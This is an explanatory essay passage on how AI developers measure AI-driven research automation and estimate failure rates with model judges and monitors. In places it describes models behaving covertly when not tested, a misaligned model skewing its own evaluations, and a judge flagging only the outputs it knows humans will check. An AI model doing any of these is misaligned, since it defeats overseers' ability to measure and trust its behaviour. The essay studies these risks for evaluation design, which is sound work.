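In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July. Claude then researched how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude judges rated it on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). The index put 26% of the work at AL4 (Claude leads and a person supervises) in August, up from less than 1% in February.

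Claude produced the ratings, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss the index. If the same judges rated both months and often mistook human-led work for AI-led work, they should have done so in February too. They put less than 1% of February's work at AL4, which limits how often they could have made this mistake that month.

It doesn't limit their mistakes in August as tightly. By then more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above (at AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction). Far more tasks were therefore near the line between AL3 and AL4, where a generous judge could easily rate them AL4. The rise is probably real, but the exact figure of 26% depends on how Claude draws that line.

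Models also choose most of what human reviewers see. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time. A monitor checks each action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the August decisions that Anthropic analysed. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people receive about 50 of the highest-priority cases. Reading those cases can't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed. To estimate that number, people would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

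Developers sometimes use a model to help run its own tests. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results, often under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the measurements. It didn't think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but it based that judgement partly on other tests of the same model.

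METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has checked part of the wider argument by reviewing what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claimed about automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR doubted some of the survey evidence because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models and came out months before the index.

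### Using a judge without trusting it

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's outputs are bad. People could label a random sample, but their time is expensive. A model judge could score every output cheaply, but its scores might be biased. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, a way to combine human labels with model scores.

Let Y be 1 if people would label an output bad and 0 if they wouldn't. Let F be 1 if the judge flags it and 0 if it doesn't. Then

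average of Y = average of F + average of (Y − F)

This is true of any judge, however bad, because the two F terms cancel. The judge can supply the first average by scoring every output. The second is the judge's average error, which people can estimate from a random sample.

Suppose the judge flags 2% of 10,000 outputs. People label a separate random sample of 500, in which the judge flags 10. They find 25 bad outputs, including all 10 that the judge flagged, so the judge missed 15. Its average error is 15 ÷ 500 = 3%, and the corrected rate is 2% + 3% = 5%.

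To see how precise this is, we add the uncertainty from the two parts:

variance = (variance of F) ÷ 10,000 + (variance of Y − F) ÷ 500

A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p × (1 − p), so the first part is 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.000002. In the labelled sample, Y − F is 1 for the 15 missed outputs and 0 for the rest, so the second part is 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 500, or about 0.000058. The square root of their sum is about 0.78%. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on either side of the estimate, from about 3.5% to 6.5%.

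With only the 500 human labels, the estimate would still be 5%, but the interval would be about 3.1% to 6.9%. People would need to label about 790 outputs to get the same precision without the judge, so the judge reduced their labeling by more than a third even though it missed 60% of the bad outputs.

A bad enough judge makes the interval wider. If it flagged 5% of outputs at random, the noise from its mistakes would widen the interval from 1.9 points either way to about 2.7. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its scores don't match people's labels.

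Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. This limit matters for checking successive generations of models, where the judge is normally the weaker model.

The correction doesn't require the judge to be honest, but the judge must have no information about which outputs people will label. Otherwise it could flag every bad output in the labelled sample and none elsewhere. People would then find no errors in its scores, and the estimate would be 0% when the true rate was 5%. A simple precaution is to draw the 500 outputs for labelling at random only after the judge has scored all 10,500.

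Developers need to make the comparison separately for each model and judge, as Kim and colleagues recommend, because a judge that rates one model accurately may overrate another that is more closely related to the judge. This method would suit Anthropic's index well. If people rated a random 400 of the 15,000 tasks, their ratings alone would be enough to estimate a share near 26% to within about four points, a small margin compared with the rise since February.

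The result is only a rate. Of the 10,000 outputs in the example, about 500 are bad and the judge flagged about 200 of them, so roughly 300 bad outputs remain unidentified among those it passed. In an inductive argument, such a rate can help estimate the chance that a step goes wrong, but it can't show that any particular step was safe.

### Failures too rare for a sample

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so 3,000 checks without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

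A failure rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, all labelled by people.

The judge doesn't remove this limit. If it flagged nothing and people found no faults in 500 labelled outputs, the interval formula would give a fault rate of 0%, plus or minus 0, but 500 outputs only justify an upper limit of about 0.6%. People can find more faults by also reading everything the judge flags, but this doesn't reveal the faults the judge misses. To set a tighter limit on those, they have to check more unflagged outputs.

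### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the labelled outputs resemble those the model will produce in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make that assumption false.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that a user needs. Special training reduced the rate from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested.

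Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and takes no covert actions in those, but takes covert actions in 2% of the rest. The developer will measure a rate of 0.4% across all tests. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate could be 2%. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.4% more precisely.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no new cases of serious misalignment in early testing. However, the model often remarked that it was being tested. Because of this, Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it decided not to give a formal assessment.

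Developers can avoid the problem by drawing the labelled sample from real use instead of tests. If the model can't distinguish the cases people will read from the rest, it can't treat them differently. But any harm may already have happened by the time people read them. A sample of real use also provides little evidence about a model that would misbehave only when a rare opportunity arises, because that opportunity may not have come up yet.

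### Faults that people miss

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct the judge's estimate, so any errors people make in labelling carry over into the result. Suppose the sample of 500 contains 15 more bad outputs that neither the judge nor the people noticed. The true rate is then about 8%, but the method still gives 5%, with an interval of 3.5% to 6.5%, which excludes the true rate. Labelling more outputs would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

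Adding more human judges helps with careless slips but much less with mistakes they share. People's errors on Kohli's test also overlapped, according to the formula for effective votes, though less than the models' did. People judging a long piece of code or research may all find the same false argument convincing.

For some tasks, people can get better labels by waiting to see what happens. A forecast turns out right or wrong, and a fault in a program may eventually cause a crash. Waiting does not help with a back door that nobody has used yet, because there is no outcome to label.
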